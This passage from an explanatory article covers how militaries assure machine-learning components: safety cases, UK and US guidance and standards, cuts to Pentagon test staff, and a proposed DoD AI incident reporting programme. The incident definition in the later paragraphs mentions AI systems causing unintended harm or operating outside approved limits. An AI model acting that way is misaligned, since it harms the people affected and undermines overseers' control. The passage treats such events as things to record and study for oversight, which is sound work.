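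A safety case suits a learned component better than a fixed list of tasks does. If no code review can support a claim, the team has to find other evidence or weaken the claim. But the argument can still leave out the condition that matters. If nobody thinks of muddy buses, a well-organised case with plenty of good evidence about clean buses may hide the omission.

The UK's rules for AI are also wide in scope. UK MoD's *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* covers software that recognises objects in surveillance pictures, so it would apply to a recogniser like the scout's even though an operator makes the decision. It also covers tools that suggest courses of action and language models used in human resources, but not public search engines or predictive text on phones. The Military Aviation Authority's *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Safety Critical Systems*,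 a notice published in February 2024, gives guidance on AI that directly influences an aircraft's flight path, propulsion or safety features.

Civil aviation has had the same trouble with code reviews. Under its established software rules, engineers trace code back to requirements, which doesn't work for weights. The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE set out to address this with a joint standard for machine learning, ARP6983/ED-324. In drafting it, they have concentrated on models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service. That scope would fit the track classifier better than a system that keeps adapting in the field.

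American practice also allows for safety cases. The Joint Services Software Safety Authorities list one among the documents a customer may request. The 2025 guidebook describes an "assurance package", a collection of arguments that a system is trustworthy enough for its intended use. The package must include evidence that the model does its job, that it does nothing undesirable, and that people will use it correctly. This evidence can come from simulation, formal proofs and diagnostic tools as well as ordinary tests. Engineers proposed a claims-based framework for US military AI the same year.

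### Who collects the evidence?

US rules have moved towards requiring evidence about the trained model, but mostly in advice to testers. The safety standard, which contracts can make binding, still requires code review for the most dangerous software. It has always required safety testing too, so only the emphasis has changed. There is still no rule for how much evidence a learned component needs, or in which conditions.

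Relying more on tests also requires more testers. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's operational test office, which oversees trials of weapons under realistic conditions, to shrink to 46 people, about half its previous size. Testing continued because the armed services run most of the trials themselves, but the office had fewer staff to check the services' plans and results independently, just as learned components were making both harder to judge.

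In 2026, policymakers have pushed for speed while also calling for oversight. A U.S. Senate (2026) bill would make it policy to use AI and autonomy as much as practicable, with continuous and rigorous human oversight to ensure compliance with weapon safety rules and the law of war. In November the Pentagon's AI office, which had produced test frameworks and tools for responsible AI, became the Super Intelligence Office. The new name, logo and website reported in Soldier Systems' *Department of War Redesignates CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026) do not change what a programme has to test.

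A House subcommittee's proposal from May 2026 could matter more. *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, describes a draft programme for recording and analysing AI incidents across the Department of Defense. Incidents would include any event in which an AI system causes unintended harm or could foreseeably do so, operates outside its approved limits, or suffers a material loss of performance. Military staff and contractors could report incidents through a protected process, but contractors would be protected only in that a good-faith report could not by itself lead to action against their contract. The draft also proposed a framework for deploying AI models rapidly.

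Such records could give engineers some of the experience with learned components that they already have with amplifiers. A condition that triggers errors in one model might also trigger them in another, although the error rate would not transfer reliably, even to the same model after retraining. If one contractor reported that its recogniser misnames trucks seen from steeply above, every other contractor would know to test its own recogniser on photographs taken from that angle.
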